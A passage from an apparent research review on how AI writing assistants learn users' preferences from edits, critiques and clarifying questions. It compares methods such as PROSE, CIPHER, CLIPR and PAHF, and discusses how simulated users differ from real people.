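(1.07 − 0.14) / (1.83 − (−1.00)) = 0.93 / 2.83 ≈ 33%

On the same scale, CIPHER covered 40% of the range, PROSE 73%, in-context examples 84%, and PROSE with examples 88%.

PROSE's score doubled from the weakest model to the strongest, while the score for examples hardly changed. With Qwen2.5-7B, adding a description to the examples made the drafts slightly worse.

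PROSE beat stored examples only with GPT-4o, scoring 1.35 against 1.32. That lead is smaller than the standard errors and came entirely from emails, where PROSE scored 1.55 and examples 1.40. On summaries, examples scored higher, 1.24 against 1.15. GPT-4o also wrote the user's texts and judged the drafts, which may have favoured descriptions written by the same model.

The descriptions were still far from precise. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means "slightly similar" to the user's true preferences and 2 means "moderately similar", PROSE averaged 1.49 and the better version of CIPHER averaged 1.46. Even with GPT-4o, PROSE reached only about 1.9. PROSE produced much better drafts than CIPHER, but its descriptions were not much closer to the user's true preferences.

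The methods ranked differently on PRELUDE, where the researchers told every method the source of each document. On summaries, the edit distance was 9 with PROSE, 34 with the better version of CIPHER, 104 with examples and 108 with no preferences. Examples may do better on PLUME because the user writes the whole text in a striking style, which gives the model more to copy.

### Which preferences suit each method

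With GPT-4o, examples did best on preferences for a strong overall structure, such as writing a summary in the style of a tweet. PROSE did best on preferences about tone, such as wanting emails about paper reviews to be sharply critical.

A possible reason, based on the learning logs, is that the models often listed parts of the tweet format, such as emojis and one or two hashtags, instead of naming it. An example shows the whole layout, which the model can copy without naming it. Tone is harder to copy from an example because the model first has to separate it from the text's subject.

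Vectors also have trouble with unusual formats. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made a vector for each of 36 style preferences from PLUME and added it to the internal calculations of two small models. A step-by-step structure and a formal tone were among the easiest to produce this way, while rhyme, screenplay format and question-and-answer format were among the hardest. Every method they tested for combining several vectors weakened the individual preferences, whereas a written description can list them together.

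### Where the improvement over CIPHER came from

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested several reduced versions of PROSE, again averaged over the four models and both tasks.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| CIPHER | 0.14 |
| CIPHER's one-step method with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 |
| PROSE, inferring from the user's text alone | 0.65 |
| PROSE, comparing the user's text with one draft | 0.76 |
| PROSE, revising several times against that same draft | 0.98 |
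| PROSE with a new draft for each revision, but no verification | 1.02 |
| Full PROSE | 1.07 |

Better prompts alone raised the score from 0.14 to 0.74. That accounts for about 21 of the 33 percentage points, so most of the gain came from the prompts rather than from revision or verification. CIPHER's prompt specifies a short phrase, and with GPT-4o its descriptions averaged about 64 characters. Descriptions from the one-step version with PROSE's prompts were about 330 characters long. Much of the trouble with generic descriptions therefore seems to come from CIPHER's prompt.

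The full method scored about 15 percentage points higher than using the user's text alone, and more than half of that gain came from allowing several revisions. Verification added less than 2 points, because the components it removed rarely contradicted the true preferences. Many described things the model did anyway, and others didn't affect its output when they didn't fit the new task. A false rule that leaves the drafts unchanged can still mislead a user who reads the list, and PLUME's scores don't measure that.

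### Judgements by people

Sixteen people, three of them machine learning researchers, compared pairs of texts that the assistant had written after seeing all the earlier samples. Each comparison of two methods used 20 pairs, drawn from two preference sets for emails and two for summaries. PROSE with examples won 69.4% of the time against examples alone and 91.8% against CIPHER. (The paper calls this combination "PLUME+ICL", apparently a slip for PROSE with in-context learning.) Participants didn't compare PROSE alone with examples alone, so the results support using both but don't show that people would prefer descriptions to examples.

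### The cost of learning and using a description

While learning, PROSE used 5.87 times as many prompt tokens as the one-step version and generated 6.07 times as many tokens. Once learned, its descriptions take up about a tenth of the prompt tokens that examples need. An assistant that writes many drafts for each sample it learns from could save enough tokens to make up for the extra ones used in learning. Using PROSE with examples loses this advantage because the full texts go back into the prompt.

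The order of the rules also matters. In an early version, the researchers sorted the components by length before merging them, and performance was 11% lower than when they kept the model's original order. They take this as a sign that a description works best in the model's "own words". If so, a user who tidies a list of rules could make the drafts worse without changing what any rule means.

### Comparisons from 2026

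Newer studies haven't produced a clear winner either. Gröner and Chiou had GPT-4o simulate users who needed summaries for four audiences. A running list of written preferences worked about as well as using the five latest pairs of drafts and edits as examples, and better for a high-school class. Both methods improved after the first edit but not after later ones.

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested whether assistants could infer a preferred answer style from the way users write their requests. For each new user, the system found three similar users and gave the model either written summaries of their preferences or examples of answers they had rated best and worst. With Qwen-3.5-27B, summaries raised a judge's score by 0.26 and examples raised it by 0.22, but the gap between the two was well within the variation between runs. Neither helped the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

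The amount of evidence mattered more. As the history grew from one conversation to four, the gain from summaries rose from 0.05 to 0.40, while the gain from examples rose only from 0.18 to 0.23, so summaries started out behind examples and ended up ahead. But the two methods also searched for similar users differently, and none of the examples came from the user's own writing.

A system can also put both rules and examples in the prompt. In *Learning What to Keep*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models five of a user's past texts and tested whether rules inferred from feedback improved their scores. Letting the models update their rules changed the average score by less than one point out of 100, up for one model and down for two. With a written profile of the user, scores were 2.4 to 3.4 points lower than with the past texts and no rules. Training the models to write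 and use rules helped far more.

Their scoring also covers the risk that names and details from stored past texts can turn up in new ones. On emails, two of the three models scored higher without the past texts.

*ProTTT* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for larger histories. Adding a written profile to everything known about a user improved results on one task and worsened them on two others. But in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026), where the task was to predict what would persuade a given person, a profile from a system built for that task gave substantially better predictions than raw history. Adding more records to the raw history sometimes made its predictions even worse.

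Imitations of a real person's style fall well short whether the model works from a written description or from stored examples. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) used Qwen3 32B to imitate 50 bloggers, either from five of their posts or from a written profile. On an authorship measure, posts by the same blogger had a similarity of 0.756 and posts by different bloggers 0.626. Imitations based on five posts scored 0.508, and those based on a profile also scored below 0.626, so both were less similar to the target blogger's writing than another blogger's posts were.

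## How do critiques and answers to questions become rules?

CIPHER and PROSE have to infer the reason for an edit. A user can state the reason in a critique or an answer to a question, as in "I don't greet people I talk to every day". But this remark is about one draft, and the assistant needs an instruction for later drafts.

### Rules that people write by hand

Before building ConstitutionMaker, Petridis and colleagues watched eight professionals (two designers and six software engineers) write rules for chatbots of their choice. All had written prompts before but still found the task difficult. They had to put an intuitive reaction to a reply into words and then phrase it as an instruction the model would follow. Rules worked better when they specified both what should happen and when.

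Some of the 79 rules the researchers collected are unconditional, meaning they apply to every reply. These rules give the chatbot a personality ("Act grumpy all the time"), restrict what it talks about, or set the form of its replies.

The condition in a conditional rule can depend on the whole conversation, as when a travel chatbot should write an itinerary only after collecting all the details. It can also depend on the user's latest message, such as a mention of what they ate the night before, or on what the chatbot is about to do, such as give a list of suggestions. Some conditional rules take several replies to carry out. For example, one participant wanted a role-playing game in which the player never succeeds at the first attempt.

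In the email example, "no greetings" is unconditional and "no greeting for this colleague" is conditional. To follow the second rule, the assistant has to check each email's recipient.

### From praise, a critique or a rewrite to a rule

ConstitutionMaker shows three possible replies at each turn of a test conversation, because participants in the first study found it hard to imagine how an acceptable reply could be better. The user can then produce a rule in three ways:

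- Praise: a model suggests three reasons why a reply is good. The user picks one or writes another, and the model turns it into a rule.
- Critique: the steps are the same, but with reasons why the reply is bad. The chatbot then writes new replies using the new rule.
- Rewrite: the user changes the reply. The model first describes how the two versions differ and then writes a rule based on that description. Petridis and colleagues found that this reasoning step produced rules that captured the difference better.

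The user can edit each rule and rewind the conversation to test it.

When the model turns a critique into a rule, it often adds a condition that the user left out. One participant told a travel chatbot about a planned week in Japan and immediately received a seven-day itinerary. The participant criticized the reply for ignoring the user's interests. The model turned this into a rule that the chatbot should ask about interests whenever the user mentions a location, before providing an itinerary. The participant was happy with the rule, although the model had guessed that it should apply when the user mentions a location.

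### What the participants thought

Fourteen professionals then wrote rules for two chatbots, a holiday planner and a meal planner. They used ConstitutionMaker for one chatbot and a reduced version for the other, with 20 minutes for each. The reduced version showed one reply at a time, and participants had to write the rules themselves. The researchers varied the order of the versions and encouraged participants to write at least ten rules per chatbot.

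| Average per participant | ConstitutionMaker | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written per chatbot | 6.78 | 4.42 |
| "My rules can guide the chatbot effectively" (1–7) | 5.79 | 4.00 |
| "Turning feedback into rules was easy" (1–7) | 5.86 | 3.93 |
| "I could write rules quickly" (1–7) | 5.86 | 3.64 |
| "I had to work hard mentally" (1–7) | 3.00 | 5.21 |

(The statements are shortened. All five differences were statistically significant.)

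Twelve of the 14 participants preferred ConstitutionMaker. Of the 95 rules they wrote with it, 42% came from praise, 30% from critiques and 14% from rewrites, and they typed 15% directly. Participants found rewriting cumbersome.

Participants chose one of the model's suggested reasons 37 of the 40 times they praised a reply, but wrote their own reason 20 of the 28 times they criticised one. The suggestions could help people put a reaction into words. One participant disliked a reply that named the best pizzeria, but could not explain why until they read the suggestion that it ignored the other pizzerias on the list. However, the model supplied the reason behind 45 of the 95 rules. A user could accept a plausible reason that had little to do with their original reaction, and the study didn't test how often this happened.

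Praise also produced rules that corrections would have missed. Participants using the reduced version mostly wrote a rule when the chatbot did something wrong. One explained that a chatbot already doing the right thing doesn't need a rule. Systems that learn from edits also miss rules about what they already do well.

The study measured how participants felt about their rules, not how well the chatbots behaved. Participants thought the chatbots followed the ConstitutionMaker rules better, but they knew which version they were using, and nobody independently compared the conversations. They were also playing a designer writing for other people. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the tool would capture someone's own latent preferences.

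### Rules that were too vague, too specific or contradictory

The reduced version tended to produce vague rules. One participant wrote "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" but wanted the chatbot to ask about preferences and allergies before planning any meals. Rules like this often had no effect on the replies.

Less often, ConstitutionMaker caused the opposite problem, where a rule correctly described one reply but missed the general habit behind it. One participant liked that the travel chatbot asked questions before making suggestions, and chose its question about money as the reason for praising it. This became the rule "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options". The chatbot then asked only about the budget and stopped asking the other questions the participant had liked.

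Contradictory rules appeared with both versions. A participant looking for dog-friendly hotels wanted more choice and wrote a rule requiring at least ten recommendations. Later the participant wanted help deciding between places and wrote a rule requiring only one. The chatbot alternated between the two rules. Both made sense when the participant wrote them, and a condition could have reconciled them. For example, the chatbot could list at least ten places during a search but name one when the user asks for a decision.

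Petridis and colleagues suggest that a model could compare rules in pairs to find conflicts, and could ask whoever wrote a vague rule what exactly the chatbot should do. Later systems ask the user questions from the start.

### What a question can settle

A question can settle the scope of the greeting rule. Another question, "Was the last paragraph wrong, or just unnecessary?", can settle whether the other deletion in the colleague's email reflects a style preference. To learn the same things from edits, the assistant would need to write several more emails to different people, and the user would have to correct the wrong ones.

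The assistant can also ask about something that hasn't come up in any draft, such as how to address a client the user has never written to. It can then get the first email right instead of learning from a mistake.

### CLIPR: asking before the work starts

CLIPR (conversational learning for inferring preferences and reasoning) holds a short conversation with the user and turns the answers into a numbered list of rules. Hyk and Saisubramanian designed it for assistants that choose between several acceptable actions, such as a robot that could bring iced tea, water or coffee (*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, 2026).

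CLIPR starts with about ten example tasks. Each one lists the possible actions but not the one the user would prefer. It then works as follows:

1. The model looks for features that vary between the actions and could affect the user's choice, such as temperature or sweetness.
2. It sets aside features that the conversation has already covered.
3. It asks a question about one of the remaining features.
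4. It repeats these steps until it judges that it knows enough or reaches the limit, which was ten questions in the main experiments.
5. It writes the rules, using both the conversation and the example tasks.

The examples keep the questions relevant to the work. For an email assistant, they might include messages to colleagues, clients and relatives, which would lead to a question about whether the user greets all three groups the same way.

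Answers can include conditions that an edit would not show. In one conversation, the user said to avoid caffeine after lunch. The resulting rule included the time limit and added that caffeine was fine in the morning.

The rules can also leave out part of an answer. Another user was on a diet and preferred healthy food, but also liked sweets and wanted food that was both healthy and sweet where possible. The example rule from this answer was "Always prioritize healthy food options over indulgent/unhealthy alternatives". This rule is accurate, but it omits the user's liking for sweet food, so it would not help the robot choose between an apple and plain yogurt.

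### Revising the rules after mistakes

An extended version, Adaptive CLIPR, can ask more questions once the assistant is working. It processes tasks in batches and records the share of correct choices in each. After the first batches, it considers asking a question when

μ − *a* > α*σ*

where *a* is the accuracy of the latest batch, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the accuracies recorded so far. The researchers set α to 1.5. If the mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 6 percentage points, accuracy has to fall below 71%.

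The model then decides whether to examine the failures further, whether to ask the user, and whether the answer requires a new rule. Before changing the rules, Adaptive CLIPR tests the new version on the tasks it has handled since the last update. It accepts the change only if accuracy does not fall.

In a test of this safeguard, a person deliberately gave misleading answers. Adaptive CLIPR accepted only 2 of the 60 resulting changes, and its accuracy was 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points higher than without the safeguard.

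The safeguard depends on knowing which past choices were correct, and the researchers had an answer key. An assistant in everyday use would have to rely on the user, who may be the one giving the misleading answers. Asking only after accuracy drops can also miss a rule that has been wrong from the start, because such a rule lowers the mean too and may never cause a drop large enough to prompt a question.

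### How well CLIPR chose

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR with simulated users on three sets of household tasks. In AmbiK, a kitchen robot received ambiguous instructions. In Housekeep, a robot chose one of eight places to put each object. In Mobile Manipulation, a robot fetched items for a user with a fixed order of preference, such as Coke, then Pepsi, then Sprite. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the user's preference, averaged over five language models.

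| Method | What the model has when it chooses | AmbiK | Housekeep | Mobile Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | The request alone | 50.2 | 26.9 | 33.8 |
| In-context examples | Past tasks with correct answers | 82.4 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| TidyBot | Rules inferred from past tasks with correct answers | 78.6 | 35.8 | 31.6 |
| GATE | A transcript of questions and answers | 62.3 | 31.4 | 58.8 |
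| CIPHER (better version) | Descriptions inferred from corrections | 71.7 | 42.1 | 58.4 |
| CLIPR | Rules from questions and answers | 82.6 | 41.6 | 66.3 |
| Adaptive CLIPR | The same, revised after mistakes | 84.6 | 42.5 | 67.1 |

Two other baselines, one that used example tasks without answers and one that stored explained examples, did about as well as no learning.

Asking questions helped most on Mobile Manipulation. TidyBot also writes rules, but it infers them from past choices, and it scored less than half as high as CLIPR. A few examples might show that the user once chose Coke over Sprite, but they can't cover every pair of items, while a user who answers a question can rank them all.

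On AmbiK, in-context examples were only 0.2 points behind CLIPR. On Housekeep, Adaptive CLIPR led CIPHER by 0.4 points, but each method's results varied by more than 15 points between models. CLIPR had a clearer advantage over CIPHER in efficiency. On a measure of accurate choices per call to the language model, CIPHER scored only 6% to 15% as high as Adaptive CLIPR.

The way the researchers created the users may have favoured written rules. For AmbiK, they wrote 57 rules and used them to decide which answers were correct, so the "user" was a list of rules. For Housekeep, they combined many people's judgements and chose the most common place for each type of object. A short list of rules may not be able to describe these choices, which could be one reason every method did poorly.

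Hyk and Saisubramanian also gave each model rules that another model had written. Many still worked, and a few worked better than the model's own rules, although results varied by task and model pair. A user who switches to another assistant could therefore keep much of what the first one learned, which isn't generally possible with fine-tuned weights.

### A test with 30 people

Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then tried Adaptive CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER on kitchen tasks. For CLIPR and GATE, they first answered up to five questions. The test had 14 tasks similar to the examples and 41 that differed, for instance because they involved new objects or took place outside the kitchen.

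| Tasks | Adaptive CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the examples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Different from the examples | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

GATE gives the model the unedited transcript of the conversation for each choice, so this comparison comes close to testing whether writing rules is better than storing the user's answers. Rules did much better on the similar tasks, but the difference on the new tasks was not statistically significant. Adaptive CLIPR could also revise its rules after mistakes, which may explain part of its lead. In a separate test on the same tasks with a simulated user, GATE got every similar task right and ordinary CLIPR got 94.6% right. On the new tasks, GATE scored 96.3% and ordinary CLIPR scored 97.6%.

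Participants rated Adaptive CLIPR as less effortful and less frustrating than the other two methods. The paper also reports that 93.8% of them agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately. (With one answer each from 30 people, the nearest possible figure is 93.3%.)

### PAHF: ask, act, then learn from corrections

CLIPR asks most of its questions before the work starts, while PAHF (personalized agents from human feedback) asks whenever a new task is unclear. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) developed PAHF at Meta and describe it in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. The assistant starts with no information about the user and stores what it learns as short written notes.

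For each task, PAHF retrieves the most relevant notes. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks a question and saves the answer before acting. The user then corrects the result if it is wrong. A language model checks whether the correction contains anything personal and, if so, summarises it as a note. If a very similar note already exists, the model merges the two. Otherwise, PAHF adds the new note.

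In the email example, the loop might work like this (the details are invented). The user asks for an email to a colleague, and PAHF asks whether to include a greeting. The user replies, "Not with her," and PAHF saves that as a note. Months later, the colleague becomes the user's manager, and the user wants a greeting. Because the saved note seems clear, PAHF leaves the greeting out without asking. It updates the note only after the user corrects the email.

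A saved answer can therefore stop the assistant from asking again when it should. Liang and colleagues designed their experiment to show this. It had four phases:

1. The assistant learned the preferences of a group of simulated users.
2. It handled new tasks for the same users, without any feedback.
3. The users' preferences changed, and the assistant repeated the tasks from the first phase with feedback.
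4. It handled new tasks based on the changed preferences, again without feedback.

In one set of tasks, a robot fetched or put away objects for 40 users. A user might want coffee normally but herbal tea when drowsy. In the other set, an assistant shopped for 20 users. It could buy one of three products or nothing, and a product was acceptable only if all its features suited the user. GPT-4o played both the assistant and the users, except that a fixed program judged the purchases. The table shows the percentage of tasks the assistant got right.

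| Version | Robot, original preferences | Robot, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After users changed their preferences, the version of the robot that learned only by asking questions did worse than a version with no memory. It relied on its old notes and rarely asked, even though it was often wrong.

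Most of the improvement in final scores came from corrections. Adding questions raised those scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points. Questions helped mainly during learning, when an assistant that asked first made fewer mistakes.

In the shopping tasks, all the versions with memory did much better after the preferences changed than before. The version without memory did not improve, so the later tasks were not easier for every version. This difference makes the shopping results hard to interpret, and Liang and colleagues don't discuss it.

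They also limited questions to one per task to avoid annoying users. Each product had three features that mattered, so one answer often wasn't enough to identify the right purchase.

### How many mistakes should remain?

Liang and colleagues also calculated how many mistakes an ideal version of PAHF would make. Suppose the assistant handles *T* tasks, the user's preferences change *K* times, and a share γ of the tasks is ambiguous. For each ambiguous task, the assistant asks *k* questions with *m* possible answers each. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

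*K* + γ*T* / *m*ᵏ

The first term is the number of times the user's preferences change, because each change causes one mistake, which the user corrects. The second term shrinks quickly as the assistant asks more questions. For example, if 40 of 200 emails are ambiguous and the user's preferences change twice, one question with four possible answers limits the assistant to 2 + 40/4 = 12 mistakes. With two such questions, the limit is 2 + 40/16 = 4.5.

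The calculation assumes that the user always answers truthfully, that every question narrows the possibilities as much as it can, and that one correction reveals the right action. It also penalises wrong emails but not the time the user spends answering questions, so it always favours asking more. The experiments used only simulated users, who noticed every mistake. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no way to handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback.

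### When users don't know the answer

Users can only answer questions about preferences they already have. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they imagined buying, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could answer straight away, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation.

Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature, and 44% needed both. Participants could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. But the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, so these figures don't show whether people would have stuck to their answers when buying a real sweater.

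Participants also differed in which features they needed help with. Gender was the only feature that all participants treated in the same way, so a designer can't decide in advance which questions everyone will be able to answer.

Saracay and colleagues then built a shopping test with simulated users who had to learn their own preferences in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start. After five turns of conversation, the user ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. The assistants often failed to give the examples and explanations that users needed, and some relied heavily on questions, with GPT-5.2 asking a median of nine.

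For the email assistant, this suggests showing two versions of an opening line instead of asking how formal the user wants to be. ConstitutionMaker's three replies had a similar effect. One participant who switched to the reduced version, which showed only one reply, said she sometimes didn't know what she was missing.

### Questions can make people less careful

Answering questions takes time and can affect how carefully people check the result. In an experiment with 180 people, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared an assistant that answered immediately with one that first asked two questions. Each participant made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. One of the assistant's three answers met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one.

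People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant's answers fitted their needs better. But they spent less time reviewing those answers, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted an answer as it was, including when it was wrong. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

They were especially likely to miss a mistake related to something the assistant had asked about. In one task, participants needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. An answer could follow that preference and still miss the deadline. (The answers also reflected what participants had said, so the effect may come partly from the personalised content and not only from the questions.)

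The experiment involved single answers, not stored rules. But if people check rules the same way, a user who has just answered five questions may approve a list of rules without reading it closely, and a mistake in a rule affects every later task. This possibility is also a reason to be cautious about the high agreement in the CLIPR study, where participants judged the rules after answering the assistant's questions.

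### Choosing the rules again for each task

Promptile (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets users review stored instructions each time they are about to use them. The researchers built it after studying 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users. Participants said an instruction was worth keeping only if it had reliably produced good results, so Promptile searches past chats for instructions that worked or that the user refined over time. It splits them into short fragments, such as "no more than fifty words".

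When the user starts a new prompt, Promptile retrieves up to 15 fragments that match the task and the current chat, and a language model removes the unsuitable ones. The user can edit, delete or rearrange the rest before sending the prompt. If the user repeatedly rewrites a fragment, Promptile keeps the new wording. It also lowers the priority of fragments that the user often rejects in similar situations.

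This avoids having to work out each rule's exact scope in advance. Promptile might suggest "no greeting" for an email to a client, but the user can delete that suggestion before the assistant writes anything.

Sixteen students read one academic paper with Promptile and another with ChatGPT, which had its memory turned on. With Promptile, they typed an average of 51 characters per task, compared with 92 for ChatGPT, and sent an average of 1.88 messages, compared with 2.69. Promptile did not save them time on writing prompts because they had to review its suggestions. Writing prompts took an average of 146 seconds with Promptile and 137 with ChatGPT.

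Fifteen of the 16 students changed at least one suggestion. On average, they kept about five fragments per task, deleted 1.2 and reworded 0.3. They rated their own performance higher with Promptile, but no one else assessed the quality of the answers. The students had only 15 minutes for each task, so the study doesn't show whether people would keep checking the suggestions carefully after months of use.

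## Do real people's edits reveal what they want?

Most of the methods described so far learned from simulated users, which check every draft against a fixed preference. A real person may be tired or in a hurry, or may accept a draft that is good enough. Rules inferred from a real person's edits could therefore be much less accurate than those learned from simulated users.

### The same task with GPT-4o and with people

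Gröner and Chiou ran a simplified version of PRELUDE twice, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. In both experiments, GPT-4o summarised Wikipedia articles, and the user revised each summary to suit one target audience. The researchers compared three assistants: one learned nothing, one used recent edits as examples, and one kept a running list of written preferences. They used BERTScore to score each draft by its similarity to the user's revision.

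Across 20 articles with simulated users, both learning methods helped after the first edit but improved no further. Neither method helped when the audience was managers, because GPT-4o's usual style was already close to what it considered right for them.

Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people to revise ten summaries each, either for young children watching TV or for busy managers. Of the 64 who finished, they excluded 18 who took less than five minutes, too little time to read everything, and 16 who left the first summary unchanged. That left 30 people: 9 with no learning, 13 with examples and 8 with written preferences.

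Only the group with written preferences improved significantly between the first summary and the last (*p* = 0.003). Gröner and Chiou distrust this result because all eight participants seemed to just cut sentences, with little or no rephrasing. This version of the assistant also took longer to load, which may have tired people or driven away those who cared most about the task. A participant who changes very little because they are tired gives the assistant a high score, just as a satisfied one does.

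The researchers conclude that neither method helped real people, which contradicts their simulation. But with groups this small, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. They also told participants not to spend too long on each summary, which probably encouraged small edits. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers added back the 16 people who had left the first summary unchanged.

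GPT-4o and the human participants also edited differently. In the versions for children, GPT-4o's revised summaries averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. GPT-4o repeated words more and wrote text that was easier to read. Gröner and Chiou describe its style as more extreme and more consistent than people's, which makes it easier to learn.

Participants also rated how appropriate each draft was before they edited it. The correlation between these ratings and the similarity score was only 0.37, so similarity accounted for about 14% (0.37²) of the variation in a person's ratings. How much someone edits is therefore a poor measure of how much they liked the draft.

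### Rules inferred from what a user left alone

In one case, the assistant wrote an 82-word summary about Google's NotebookLM, a note-taking tool, for children. The participant cut it to 35 words but kept "AI-driven" and the mention of PDFs and Google Docs. From this edit, GPT-4o inferred 11 preferences, including a "straightforward and factual tone" and a lack of imagery, although the participant's instructions called for something exciting and fun.

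The prompt told GPT-4o to infer preferences from the changes the user had made "(or not made)". The dry tone came from the assistant's draft, and the participant had not changed it. A rule asking for a dry tone would make the next draft dry as well.

Other participants put in more work. In the last round, one person turned a summary about an emoji-only messaging app into a chatty story and added 13 emojis. The assistant had written an ordinary summary even though its prompt included examples of this person's earlier edits.

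### How well can a model stand in for a person?

Larger studies of conversations have found similar differences. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four versions of an assistant and ranked them. GPT-4o then simulated each person, based on their background, values and stated preferences.

The simulated rankings were very close to the human ones across all users, but much less accurate for individuals. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite in 40% of trials when it read that person's conversations and in 32% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in 69% of trials. A simulation like this can help a developer choose the method that works better on average, but it is weak evidence that the method has learned what one person wants.

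*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information and complained less. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated users. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic at simulating users. On a 100-point scale of similarity to real users, the best model scored 76, while groups of people compared with one another scored 93.

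In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated an assistant's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Researchers therefore can't correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

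*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when language models edited people's essays in response to feedback, the results were far from both the original essays and the versions people would have produced by editing the essays themselves.

Simulation is still useful for ruling out weak methods with little effort. Zhou and colleagues recommend first using simulated users to compare assistants, then checking the main conclusions with people on a smaller set of tasks.

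### What users caught in personalised research reports

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant, MyScholarQA, both ways in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*. To write a report on scientific literature, MyScholarQA first infers a written profile of the user from papers they have chosen, then suggests ways to tailor the report. The user can edit the profile and the suggestions.

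The system did well in the automated tests, which used simulated researchers and a language model as judge. For example, the judge rated 97% of the statements in the system's profiles as consistent with the papers they cited.

Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the system. Participants were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, suggestions and parts of reports that they judged. In the other 27%, the researchers found nine common kinds of error that the automated tests had missed.

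One profile claimed that something applied to all of a researcher's work when it applied only to some papers. An email assistant would make the same mistake if it inferred a "no greetings" rule from one email to one colleague. Other profiles presented an ordinary convention of the field as a personal habit, or used technical terms that didn't fit the person's area. Some suggestions were so narrow that following them would have left useful material out of the report. A statement could also be accurate but unimportant to the user, and comparing it with the papers would not reveal this.

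Balepur and colleagues then checked whether a better automated test could have found these problems. They gave four language models a definition of each problem and six examples, and asked them to predict whether the user had liked an output. The test contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right about 67% of the time. None of the four models did significantly better. A model trained on many such judgements might, but the researchers didn't test one.

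Edits can also mislead because people's choices partly reflect what they think an assistant can do. One participant interviewed avoided complicated suggestions until the system seemed to have "understood the basics". People may therefore want changes they don't request.

Few researchers run this kind of check. Only two of 31 personalisation papers at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a major language technology conference, included a study with real end users.

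### Can people edit a draft into their own style?

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied writing in which people care about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows and apology letters. They recruited 100 people and analysed the 81 who finished and edited at least one draft. Each participant chose six tasks. Participants wrote some of the texts alone. For the others, they listed the details to include, then edited a draft by OpenAI's o4-mini to match their personal style.

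The researchers measured style with a model that gives similar vectors to texts by the same author. The table shows the estimated similarities for the 79% of editing tasks where participants gave personal style the highest possible importance.

| Text | Similarity to the person's unaided writing | Similarity to model-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Draft before editing | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Draft after editing | 0.56 | 0.69 |

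Editing moved the text towards the person's own style, but the edited text was still closer to the model's. A person's edited text was also more similar to other people's edited texts than to that person's unaided writing.

On average, though, participants rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone. The correlation between these ratings and the measured similarity was only 0.24.

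Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have overlooked traces of the model's style, or the measurement may detect habits that people don't consider part of their style. Participants also wrote their unaided texts for different tasks, so the measurement may understate how well the edits worked.

If people don't care about the remaining differences, their edits contain most of what an assistant needs to learn their preferences. But if they failed to notice the differences, the assistant will learn a mixture of their style and its own.

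Participants removed 23% of the 254 em dashes in the drafts, and their edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts. But participants rarely removed words such as "exploring" and "guiding", which were common in the drafts and almost absent from their own writing.

Participants also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, even though they had supplied the details. PRELUDE's assumptions don't account for these edits.

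### Why the draft influences the edit

People who start from a given value tend to end up too close to it, a bias called anchoring. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) found that people stop adjusting a starting value once it seems plausible, unless they are able and willing to look for a more accurate answer.

Edits can show what a user will tolerate rather than what they would ideally want. Suppose a user would write a 60-word email without help but accepts anything between 40 and 100 words. If the assistant drafts 150 words, the user may cut the email to 100 and send it. If the assistant drafts 40, the user may leave it unchanged. The assistant could then infer a preference for 100 words in the first case and 40 in the second, when the user would have written 60.

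*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) gives a different explanation: people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. This would also leave the final email too close to the draft. Both papers study number estimates, so they can't show how strong the effect is in writing.

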